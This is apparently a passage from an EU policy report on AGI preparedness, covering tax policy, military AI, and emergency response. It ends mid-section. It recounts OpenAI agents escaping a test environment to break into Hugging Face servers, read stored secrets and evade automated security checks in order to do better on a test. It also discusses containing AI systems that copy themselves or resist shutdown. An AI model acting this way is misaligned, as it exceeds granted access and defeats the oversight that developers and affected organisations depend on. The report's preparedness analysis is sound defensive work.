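Higher taxes on capital are the most direct answer to a falling wage share, and the necessary rates look manageable. In the calculation with real EU rates, if the wage share fell by 20 points, raising the average tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 25 per cent would keep revenue constant as a share of output. If half of the extra capital income escaped abroad, the rate on the remaining capital income would have to be about 29 per cent. Both rates are well below the 37 per cent that governments take from labour.

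Capital is hard to tax because it can move, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that higher corporate taxes may drive companies elsewhere. Governments have also been taxing capital less relative to labour for years. According to the European Commission, most countries in the OECD, a club of mainly rich democracies, taxed dividends at a higher rate than top wages in 2000, but only 12 did by 2022. When governments need money, they tend to raise labour taxes because that is politically easier, which would make AI even cheaper compared with human workers.

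The foreign-ownership results suggest that closing gaps in cross-border taxation is at least as important as raising rates. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a safeguard for cases where companies in the EU pay interest or royalties to firms outside it and no country taxes the payments. It is unclear how much this would help with AI, because subscriptions to AI services may not count as royalties. Governments could decide now whether they count, while the sums are small.

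Consumption taxes are harder to avoid, because the buyer is in Europe even if the seller is not. They already bring in 10.6 per cent of GDP, so raising another 1 per cent of GDP would require increasing their revenue by almost a tenth. Poorer households, including people who had just lost their jobs to AI, would feel the increase most because they spend a larger share of their income. Governments would have to return part of the money to them. These taxes also do not raise revenue from profits that foreign owners spend in their home countries.

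A levy on AI services would fall on what AI companies earn in a country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tested rates from zero to 40 per cent in a computer model. AI companies responded by offering less, which reduced the levy's revenue by 5 to 25 per cent, but revenue still rose with the rate. Whether the computers were in the taxing country or abroad made no difference. However, output fell to about 78 per cent of its level without the levy.

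Critics also object that lawmakers would struggle to define what they are taxing. For example, the levy might cover an AI feature inside an accounting program, or only the underlying model. The US government could treat a levy aimed mostly at American companies as a hostile act and retaliate, perhaps by restricting access to the AI. A levy would also raise very little for now, since 10 per cent of the two leading AI developers' annualised worldwide sales in spring 2026 was less than 0.1 per cent of EU governments' annual tax revenue.

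Governments can also own capital. A public fund that holds shares in AI companies, chipmakers and data centres would earn more if income shifted from wages to profits, and it would receive dividends wherever the companies book their profits. Norway's oil fund, which owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, shows that a state can invest on this scale. But Norway had oil money to invest, and most EU governments would have to borrow. A fund with a 4 per cent return would need about €4.5 trillion to pay out 1 per cent of EU GDP each year. Taxpayers would also lose money if AI shares turned out to be a bubble. Governments could start more cheaply by asking for shares whenever they subsidise a data centre or an AI company.

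Direct transfers would be the last resort if large numbers of people could no longer earn a living. A payment of €500 a month to everyone in the EU would cost about €2.7 trillion a year, or 15 per cent of GDP. That is nearly as much as EU governments now spend on all cash benefits, including pensions. Paying the same amount only to five million people who had lost their jobs would cost €30 billion a year. But officials would have to decide who qualifies, which is difficult because AI is rarely the only reason for a dismissal. A universal payment makes sense only if AI has produced enough growth to fund it and the state can tax that growth.

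### What to start now and what to hold ready

The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to plan for a shrinking tax base while labour markets are stable, because a crisis would leave them fewer choices. It rates the political chances of its own proposal as low and says that no easy solutions seem to exist. But several steps are cheap enough to take without agreement on when AGI will arrive:

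- Finance ministries can calculate what would happen to their budgets if the wage share fell by 5, 10 or 20 points, with and without profits moving abroad.
- Governments can test wage insurance and hiring subsidies for young people in a few regions, so that they know what works before millions of people need help.
- Tax authorities can work out how existing rules apply to AI services bought from abroad, and governments can start the slow negotiations on common EU rules.
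- Every country can build a system for paying residents directly. In the energy crisis of 2022, Germany had no quick way to do this.

Large increases in capital taxes, an AI levy and broad transfers would be harmful or wasteful if AI progress stalled, so governments should draft them now and hold them in reserve. Figures on wages and employment could trigger them. Each draft should specify where the money would come from. Otherwise, governments would probably borrow to pay for the first months, just as their revenue from taxes on wages was starting to fall.

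## Preparing armed forces and defence industry

Armed forces are funded from the same taxes as pensions and hospitals, and their share is rising. In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence by 2035. Much of the money will buy ships, tanks and aircraft that stay in service for decades, so governments are now choosing equipment that will be in use when AGI could plausibly exist. A preparedness plan has to identify which purchases would still be useful if AGI existed and what else the forces would need.

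### Cheap weapons in large numbers

The best evidence of what AI does on a battlefield comes from drones that steer themselves in the last stretch of flight. In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by video link, which jammers can cut as the drone nears its target. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, estimates that average pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 per cent of the time and elite pilots up to 75 per cent. He says drones that recognise the target and steer themselves at the end hit more than 80 per cent of the time, and their operators need only about 30 minutes of training. His figures come from conversations with people in the field, not from controlled tests.

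Suppose a drone costs €500 and a guidance system adds €200 (both prices are invented). If 20 per cent of drones hit without the system, an army needs five drones per hit, at a cost of €2,500. If 80 per cent hit with it, the army needs 1.25 drones per hit, at a cost of €875. Armies with few trained people gain most from the system, and Joshi points out that Europe's armies are small and lack reserves.

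Cheap weapons can also beat better ones by sheer number. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, use a formula from the First World War, Lanchester's square law:

- Fighting strength = quality × number²

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the researchers' example. One side has 300 excellent aircraft, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, for a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000. The other has 950 simple ones, for a strength of 950² = 902,500. The simple aircraft win, with about 300 left. Three times the number makes up for nine times the quality, so the simple aircraft are the better buy if they cost less than a third as much. The researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter.

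The formula assumes that all aircraft can fight at once. If the 950 arrived in two waves of 475, the 300 would defeat both waves and have about 200 left. A large fleet is therefore worth little without the launch sites, fuel and coordination to use it all at once.

Specialised AI can change warfare without AGI. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small, specialised model that helps cheap drones hit their targets can matter more in war than a far more powerful general one. AGI could still speed up the design of such models and let a few people manage thousands of machines.

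### Deception, planning and new weapons

AI can help an army hide its own forces as well as find the enemy's. Burdette and colleagues describe "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to gaps in satellite coverage. According to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), generative AI can also produce false radar, heat and sound signals meant to fool other machines. An earlier article in War on the Rocks suggested that an army could also put signs of forgery into its genuine messages, so that the enemy never learns to tell them from fakes.

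Burdette and colleagues expect that forces will still be able to hide from very capable AI, partly because combining data from many sensors is a type of problem that no known method can always solve quickly. But approximate solutions to such problems are often good enough, and the famous successes of military deception, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, predate AI. The case for large-scale deception is plausible but weaker than the case for drones.

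A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that, in military planning, smaller staffs built around AI agents produced more workable options, and faster, than larger traditional staffs. Better options can still be risky. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Germany's attack on France in 1940 could have ended in the encirclement of the German army if the French and British had understood it sooner. AGI might have proposed the same plan, but the risk would have remained. In logistics, Negele and colleagues expect that AI could let states field more forces from the same resources.

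Automated weapons research is the most speculative route. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee that AGI might suddenly lead to a "decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. In the ChinaTalk interview, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, gives more concrete examples, such as materials that make aircraft harder to detect, batteries for laser weapons and new ways to find submarines. He adds that it is hard to predict which breakthroughs would come, or when.

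### Nuclear forces and decision time

A breakthrough in finding submarines would be particularly dangerous for Europe, because Britain's nuclear deterrent relies entirely on them and France's mostly does. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI far beyond human level could locate even the quietest submarines and destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government risking such a strike, since a single surviving missile could do intolerable damage. Britain and France should still test every year whether the best available AI can find their own submarines.

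Negele and colleagues expect AI to improve early warning, but also to add new weaknesses and leave leaders less time to decide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that states might then delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, and doubts that the assurances some governments have given rule this out for every nuclear power. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had time to doubt the report and correctly judged it a false alarm. Software built to deceive would make such false alarms more likely, whether by accident or on purpose.

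### Whether a lead would be decisive

Some analysts believe that the first country with very advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. A US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. By his count, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because automated research would compress decades of weapons development into that time.

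Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, disputes the usual explanation that better weapons and air power kept coalition losses low in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Marines mostly drove 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though they also met Iraqi units that fought back. Air power had not removed the opposition either, since about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing. Biddle concludes that new weapons were so effective because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, and that neither the weapons nor the mistakes alone would have produced such a one-sided result. Other scholars debated his account in the same journal a year later. If he is right, a European army facing an opponent with better AI could limit its losses through skill, so cutting training to pay for AI would be a mistake.

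Single weapons have rarely decided wars. Negele and colleagues list the tank, stealth technology and the machine that helped to break the German Enigma code among the possible exceptions. But the First World War continued for more than two years after Britain first used the tank in September 1916, and the tank was only one of many causes of its end. Opponents also adapt to new weapons. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides countered drones with jammers and simple nets.

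A new weapon takes time to build as well as to invent. The table gives invented figures for a new interceptor missile.

| Step | Today | With automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 months | 2 months |
| Testing | 12 months | 6 months |
| Building the factory | 18 months | 18 months |
| First large batch | 12 months | 12 months |
| Training the troops | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 72 months | 44 months |

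Design becomes twelve times as fast, but the whole process takes only 39 per cent less time. Production can be a bottleneck even for simple goods. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, and by the deadline they had delivered about half. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. That would require AI that can do physical work, which goes beyond AGI as defined here.

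Software avoids most of these delays. An army could send a better guidance program to thousands of drones overnight, and cyberattacks need no factory. The first military shock from AGI would therefore probably come through software for existing equipment. Weisiger agrees that AGI could most plausibly outdo people in cyber operations, though systems with no outside connection would remain hard to reach.

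Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to disrupt war immediately and totally, while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers AI unlikely to change military affairs fundamentally. Historical evidence suggests that AI would give a large advantage that takes years to develop fully. This evidence is a poor guide to AI far beyond human level, however, because no past army had anything similar. A plan should prepare mainly for fast changes in software and slower changes in equipment, but also include a worst case in which a rival overturns nuclear deterrence.

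### What European defence documents plan for

The European Commission's *Joint White Paper for European Defence Readiness 2030* (2025) is the EU's main recent document on rearmament. European Security & Defence's *EU White Paper on Readiness* (2025) lists the seven capability gaps that the Commission wants member states to close, including one for drones and another for AI, quantum technology and other fields. The EU's later Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap, which the Council of the EU has published, draws lessons from Ukraine and covers AI, autonomous systems and new defence companies.

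SAFE, the largest new EU funding instrument, offers governments €150 billion in loans for joint purchases. Its rules already address part of the dependence problem. If a government uses a SAFE loan for military AI, the contractor must be able to change the design without restrictions from countries outside the scheme.

NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024 to take account of generative AI, and in 2025 its members agreed that they would generally bring new technology into service within 24 months. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promises that a "digital targeting web" will link sensors and weapons by 2027. France set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024, and its National Strategic Review of July 2025 counts AI among the technologies changing warfare. Germany's 2025 coalition agreement names AI, uncrewed systems and cloud computing as priorities for the armed forces.

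None of these documents appears to treat AGI as a planning case, with forces, stocks or budgets that would change if it arrived early. Classified plans may go further. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024) had already included the possible emergence of AGI among the risks that military AI raises, so the idea was available to the drafters.

### What the AI Act leaves out

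The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. Lawmakers excluded these systems because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and because they considered the law of war a more suitable framework for weapons.

Whether the Act's military exemption applies depends on how a system is used. The Act covers an image-recognition system sold to hospitals, but not a version built only for choosing military targets. If a police force later uses the military version, the Act then covers it. A general-purpose model that is also on the civilian market must still meet the Act's rules for such models, but those rules do not cover what an army does with it.

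International law fills part of the gap by requiring most European states to check whether a new weapon would break the law of war before they use it. But the treaty that imposes this duty sets no standard for testing software that changes every month, and governments rarely publish their reviews. National parliaments could close the gap by requiring defence ministries to have the software tested by a unit that does not report to the buyer, repeat the tests after every major update, and report serious failures confidentially to a parliamentary committee.

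### What to put in the plan

Classified work needs its own **computers and models**. A data centre with 10,000 advanced chips would draw about 15 megawatts and cost €375–675 million, on the cost assumptions used earlier for European data centres. The European Defence Agency estimates that EU countries spent €381 billion on defence in 2025, so the centre would cost less than 0.2 per cent of that. It could run stored open-weight models and train specialised ones on secret data, but it could not train a frontier model. Smaller countries could share a centre if they agreed beforehand who gets priority in a crisis.

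**Procurement** has to keep up with software. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every three months, NATO's limit of 24 months allows eight doublings between choosing a system and using it. At seven months per doubling, it allows more than three. Britain's review sets deadlines of two years to sign a contract for major equipment, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology. Ministries can also buy the aircraft or drone separately from its software, with the right to replace the software and use the data it collects. A large stockpile of drones would age quickly, so it makes more sense to keep a moderate stock and pay manufacturers to hold extra production lines ready. Ministries could activate those lines in response to an opponent's drone output or a sharp fall in the hit rate of their own drones.

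Rules on **human control** have to work at realistic combat speeds. Horowitz imagines one person overseeing 50 weapons that steer themselves on the final approach to their targets. If that person spent ten seconds checking each target, the last weapon would wait more than eight minutes. Control therefore has to start before launch, when a commander sets the area, the time limit and the permitted type of target, and decides what a weapon does if it loses contact. For nuclear weapons, where speed is a danger, a plan should bar AI from making launch decisions and require confirmation from a second source that uses different sensors.

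**Testing** should include a team whose job is to fool the system. Another report republished by The Republic of Agora warns that the US defence department cannot yet confidently predict how algorithms will behave in sensitive uses such as sensor and firing networks. European ministries have less experience of such systems and are unlikely to predict this much better.

**Data centres and model weights** become military targets once armies depend on them. A thief who copied a targeting model could test it repeatedly to find camouflage that defeats it. Armies should keep such weights on computers with no outside connection, limit how many people can copy them, and plan how to replace a stolen model quickly. They should have at least two data centres that can take over from each other, and field headquarters need smaller models that work without those centres. AI that defends a network must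 also be secured, because an attacker who takes it over may gain access to everything it monitors.

**Training** should produce officers who can question an AI's advice and keep working when the network fails. An annual exercise with all AI switched off would show which skills are disappearing.

These preparations lose value if allies cannot fight together. NATO already gives its members targets for the forces they should provide. European governments could ask its planners to also test those targets against an opponent whose military software is two years ahead, and against a crisis in which the United States withdraws its AI. Preventive attacks on AI projects, and deterrence against them, are as much a matter for diplomacy as for force planning.

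### American systems or European ones

In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data for commanders, from the US company Palantir, only six months after defining what it needed. In the same year the German armed forces' IT provider ordered a version of Google's cloud that runs in the provider's own data centres, disconnected from the internet. American systems are available now, have been used more than most European ones, and make it easier to fight alongside US troops.

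But NATO was among the organisations that lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. In March 2025, Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week while the country was at war. A system in a sealed German data centre would keep working for a time after a similar decision, because nobody could switch it off remotely, but it would still need updates, spare parts and licences.

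The cost of an alternative depends on the task. Drone guidance needs small models that run on the weapon itself, and European companies can build them. Staff work needs a capable language model, though not necessarily the best one. France has signed a framework agreement with Mistral that lets its forces use the company's models on French infrastructure. Matching the best American models in cyber operations or weapons research would mean funding a European frontier developer, which would cost many billions of euros and might still fail.

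How much Europe loses by settling for the cheaper options depends on which kind of AI matters most in war. *The LLM Mirage* favours small, specialised models. OpenAI, which sells more general models, thinks those may have the greatest potential to change security. Battlefield evidence from Ukraine so far supports the first view, but the second would quickly become more plausible if AGI took over the design of weapons and software.

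European forces can use American AI where it is better, as long as they can fight without it. No weapon should need a foreign server to fire, and every headquarters should have a European or open-weight model ready and practise using it. Early-warning systems need the strictest rule, because there would be no time to switch to a replacement.

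## Responding to AI emergencies

Most AI emergencies would probably start in civilian computer systems or laboratories rather than on a battlefield. A plan has to cover at least three kinds:

- **AI-enabled cyberattack.** People use AI to break into computer systems faster, or in more places at once, than defenders can handle.
- **AI-assisted biological attack.** Someone uses AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
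- **Loss of control.** An AI system acts outside human direction.

The EU has experienced institutions for handling cyberattacks and epidemics, but none for loss of control over AI. Loss of control also showed the widest gap between needs and improvised capacity in the pilot of capability-based planning. These three kinds of emergency can overlap. In July 2026, for example, a test at OpenAI turned into a cyberattack that no human had ordered.

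### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own) left their test environment and broke into the platform's servers, apparently to do better on the test.

The timeline below combines OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) with The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* and a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

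| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing can reach the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| 9 July | An agent leaves its test environment during a new evaluation |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
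| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI goes public |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for such models |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including the login details for the tool that had raised the June alert. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that the other models and datasets it hosts for customers were unaffected.

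OpenAI had two warnings before the attack, but the people who received them did not stop the testing. The company discovered its role almost by chance, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into hiding from people. This supports having staff check the logs as well. However, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI commissioned the review and asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. The evidence for May and June therefore comes from OpenAI's own account.

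Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must have done so within about a day of identifying its agents, but seven or eight weeks after its staff first saw models reach the internet. A duty to report escapes that have not yet harmed anyone, similar to the near-miss reports that aviation authorities already collect, might have helped. A shorter deadline for reporting attacks would not have helped, because the company did not know that it had caused one.

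### What the reporting rules required

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty already applied in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The Commission has published a reporting template, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

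It is less clear which incidents count. The Act's definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Four stolen code repositories might not qualify. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have gone further by agreeing to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

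Unreleased models are a bigger problem because the Act may not cover them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased OpenAI model, which OpenAI says was the main driver of the break-in. The Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts earlier research and testing unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to such incidents, but a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. That would be a serious gap, because a company's most capable model is often one that it is still testing.

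Two other incidents show how uneven reporting has been. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its report. The AI Office knew about the second incident, a security incident known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

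The Commission could remove much of this uncertainty with a short list of events that companies must always report, starting with any unauthorised access to someone else's computers. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to do the same for unreleased models.

The AI Office has begun to use its new powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). It wants to know, among other things, whether the companies' models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission has not found a violation so far. The Next Web reported that the unit in charge had 36 people when the powers took effect, and Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

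### An escaped agent, step by step

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company outside Europe, copies itself to rented servers in Ireland, Germany and Poland, and disrupts hospital networks in all three countries. The table shows who would handle each step of the response today and what nobody is clearly responsible for.

| Step | Who is responsible | What has no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | National cyber authorities, the AI Office for reports from developers | Linking incidents in several countries to one AI system |
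| Attribution | National governments, with support from Europol and EU intelligence analysts | Establishing that no human is directing the attack |
| Containment | Data centre operators, national police and courts, the AI Office for models on the market | Disconnecting servers in several countries at the same time |
| Public communication | National governments, which can coordinate through the Council of the EU | Explaining what the AI system can do and whom it threatens |
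| Recovery | Hospitals and other operators, with experts from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Confirming that no copies remain |

**Detection** would start in the hospitals. EU cybersecurity law gives them 24 hours to send their national authority an early warning. Much of the attack on Hugging Face took 13 hours, so a hospital could meet the deadline and still report after the damage was done. National response teams exchange technical details through the CSIRTs Network, and EU-CyCLONe links the authorities that manage large cyber crises. Members of these networks would know about three hospital attacks, while the AI Office might have a report about a missing agent. Someone would need to be responsible for connecting the two.

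According to a Paris Peace Forum white paper (2026), governments and companies have worked hard to test what models could do in a cyberattack, but there is little cross-border reporting on how attackers actually use AI and what effect this has.

**Attribution**, or deciding who is behind an attack, could divide governments. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four exercises in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) add that thousands of agents can act for one person without any outward sign of who that is, and that machines can generate false clues.

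Governments should therefore begin with measures that make sense whoever is responsible. Isolating a hospital's network limits the damage whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI agent. Sanctions against a foreign government can wait until the evidence is clear.

The EU has the least authority over **containment**. The AI Office can make a provider restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but the provider no longer controls a copy on someone else's servers. The companies that own the servers can shut the copy down if they know which customer account it is using. If they refuse or cannot find it, police need a legal basis under national law to intervene, and no EU body can order data centres in several countries to act at the same time.

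For **public communication**, governments can agree on common messages through the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) arrangements. These messages must rest on facts that, early on, only the developer may have.

Recovering from an attack by an AI that can copy itself is harder than recovering from an ordinary cyberattack. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private experts whom governments can call in, can help hospitals restore their systems. But if one hidden copy of the AI survives, the attack can start again as soon as the servers are back online.

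### A biological attack

Europe is better organised for an AI-assisted biological attack. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) monitors outbreaks, national health officials coordinate in the Health Security Committee, and the Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, buys and stockpiles medical supplies. These bodies can respond to a virus without knowing whether AI helped to design it.

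American exercises support investing in early detection. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability. Their views on policy depended heavily on whether they thought AI merely helped attackers or changed what was possible.

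Again, no one is responsible for handling the link to AI. If investigators suspect that a model helped the attacker, they need the developer's records quickly, and other developers need to know which safeguard failed. A plan should name one contact to connect the health bodies with the AI Office. Stockpiled vaccines against known diseases may not work against a new one, so masks, protective clothing and spare laboratory capacity are safer purchases.

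### Stopping a system that resists

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for containment. It defines loss of control more strictly, as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face incident does not meet that definition, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. An accident might involve trading programs that set each other off, which stops when someone breaks the connection between them. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange after prices suddenly fall. An AI system that resists control would adapt to each measure, so he proposes responding with planned steps of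 increasing severity.

| Severity | Accident | AI system that resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of affected systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, coordinated international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power, despite catastrophic side effects |

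Speed matters because software can copy itself. If an agent doubles its number of copies at a steady rate, then:

- Copies when containment starts = copies at detection × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the number of copies of an AI agent doubled every two hours (an invented figure), one copy would become 4 if the response took four hours and 4,096 if it took a day. A real agent might run out of money or servers much earlier. Governments should still decide before an emergency who may give which orders, because a day of legal argument could make a manageable incident unmanageable.

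Containment only stops the AI system from spreading. Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat completely before they reconnect anything, since the system might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to help it. Complete removal would be very hard to verify. A plan should let hospitals return to work first, on rebuilt, isolated systems, so that patients do not have to wait for investigators to confirm that the threat is gone everywhere.

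Gruetzemacher's paper leaves out detection and verification, although OpenAI's failure in May and June was to misjudge a warning, which no containment plan can correct. At Severity 2, the response might also do more harm than the emergency. A long power cut would kill people who depend on medical equipment and would soon interrupt water and food supplies. Gruetzemacher proposes investing in backup power, food and medicines so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to order one. He adds that this could deter an AI system from trying to seize control. That is speculative, but the supplies would be useful in a war or a severe storm anyway.

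### What officials learned from simulations

RAND Europe ran tabletop exercises on such a crisis in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026). In each country, fifteen to twenty senior officials who might have to manage a real crisis played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In a second turn, a competitor's equally capable open-weight model appeared, with few safeguards.

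At first the officials had some influence over the developer, but using it meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the state had promoted. They lost even that influence with the open-weight model, because nobody could recall it.

The officials ran into several problems:

- They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.
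- They could not assess the model independently and had to trust its developer.
- They did not know how exposed critical infrastructure was, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.
- They needed international cooperation, but the negotiations were too slow.

They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings or silence. To get better information from developers, Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage. A government could, for example, require developers that receive grants to hand over test results and incident logs within hours of a crisis.

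RAND has also synthesised observations from 17 games held between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios. In each game, AGI develops faster than governments can regulate it, and players work out immediate and longer-term responses. The synthesis covers the main issues, as well as the capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared sets of responses) that players thought Europe would need. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim of such games is preparedness rather than prediction.

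A simulation can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to lead, or that nobody has a developer's emergency number. It cannot show how likely a crisis is or whether the chosen response would work, because no real AI system reacts to it. The scenario also shapes the findings. Because the designers included an open-weight model, officials were bound to find that influence over one developer was not enough. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the European exercises, specialises in the independent testing that participants found they lacked. Since the officials played national cabinets, the results are less informative about how well EU bodies would work together.

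However, real events support two of the findings. OpenAI's on-call staff also misjudged how serious a warning was, and the Commission also depended on what the developer chose to tell it. Future exercises could produce stronger evidence by giving only half the teams an agreed crisis threshold and measuring how much sooner those teams took their main decisions.

### The EU's cyber plan and crisis strategy

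The European Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI on 7 July 2026, two days before the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Apart from a new centre for testing models, the main measures are these:

- **Access rules.** By the end of 2026 the Commission and ENISA are to define how European organisations can get access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities, and what the EU would do if a company or foreign government withdrew it.
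- **Safe testing.** ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to set up a platform, also by the end of 2026, where operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI on simulated networks.
- **Faster repairs.** AI now finds software flaws faster than people can fix them. A pilot campaign is to match the volunteers who maintain important open-source software with sponsors who provide staff or AI tools. A separate competition is to produce AI that helps with the repairs.
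- **Preventive checks.** The Commission encourages governments to use the Cybersecurity Reserve to search for weaknesses before an attack.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), a Washington policy group, points out that the plan creates no new legal obligations. It also warns that AI companies could face different access procedures in Europe and the United States, which might delay the tools defenders need. Its most practical objection is that if AI leads people to discover many more software flaws, manufacturers may miss the deadlines for reporting them on the EU's new platform, and ENISA may be unable to process all the reports. ENISA could respond by handling flaws in hospital and power-grid software first.

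Csernatoni and Pawlak made a more basic criticism before the plan appeared. They argued that Europe has enough rules, but wrote them for human operators and static software rather than for agents that act by themselves. The plan does little to address this because it relies largely on applying existing laws faster. It should still reduce the number of successful attacks, but it does not say who would lead the response if an AI system escaped, and it mentions biological threats only in passing.

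The EU's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 covers all hazards, from floods to armed attack. Its 30 main actions include a central crisis hub, larger stockpiles, regular EU-wide exercises and advice to households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. It has no separate response plan for AI emergencies, but the EU could add most of what such a plan would need in an annex. That would be quicker than setting up a new organisation, and crisis managers could keep using contacts and routines they already know.

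### What an emergency annex should contain

An annex for AI emergencies could be short. Its first page should name the official who takes charge and the events that trigger this, such as an AI system running outside its owner's control on servers in two or more countries. The rest of the annex would need at least the following.

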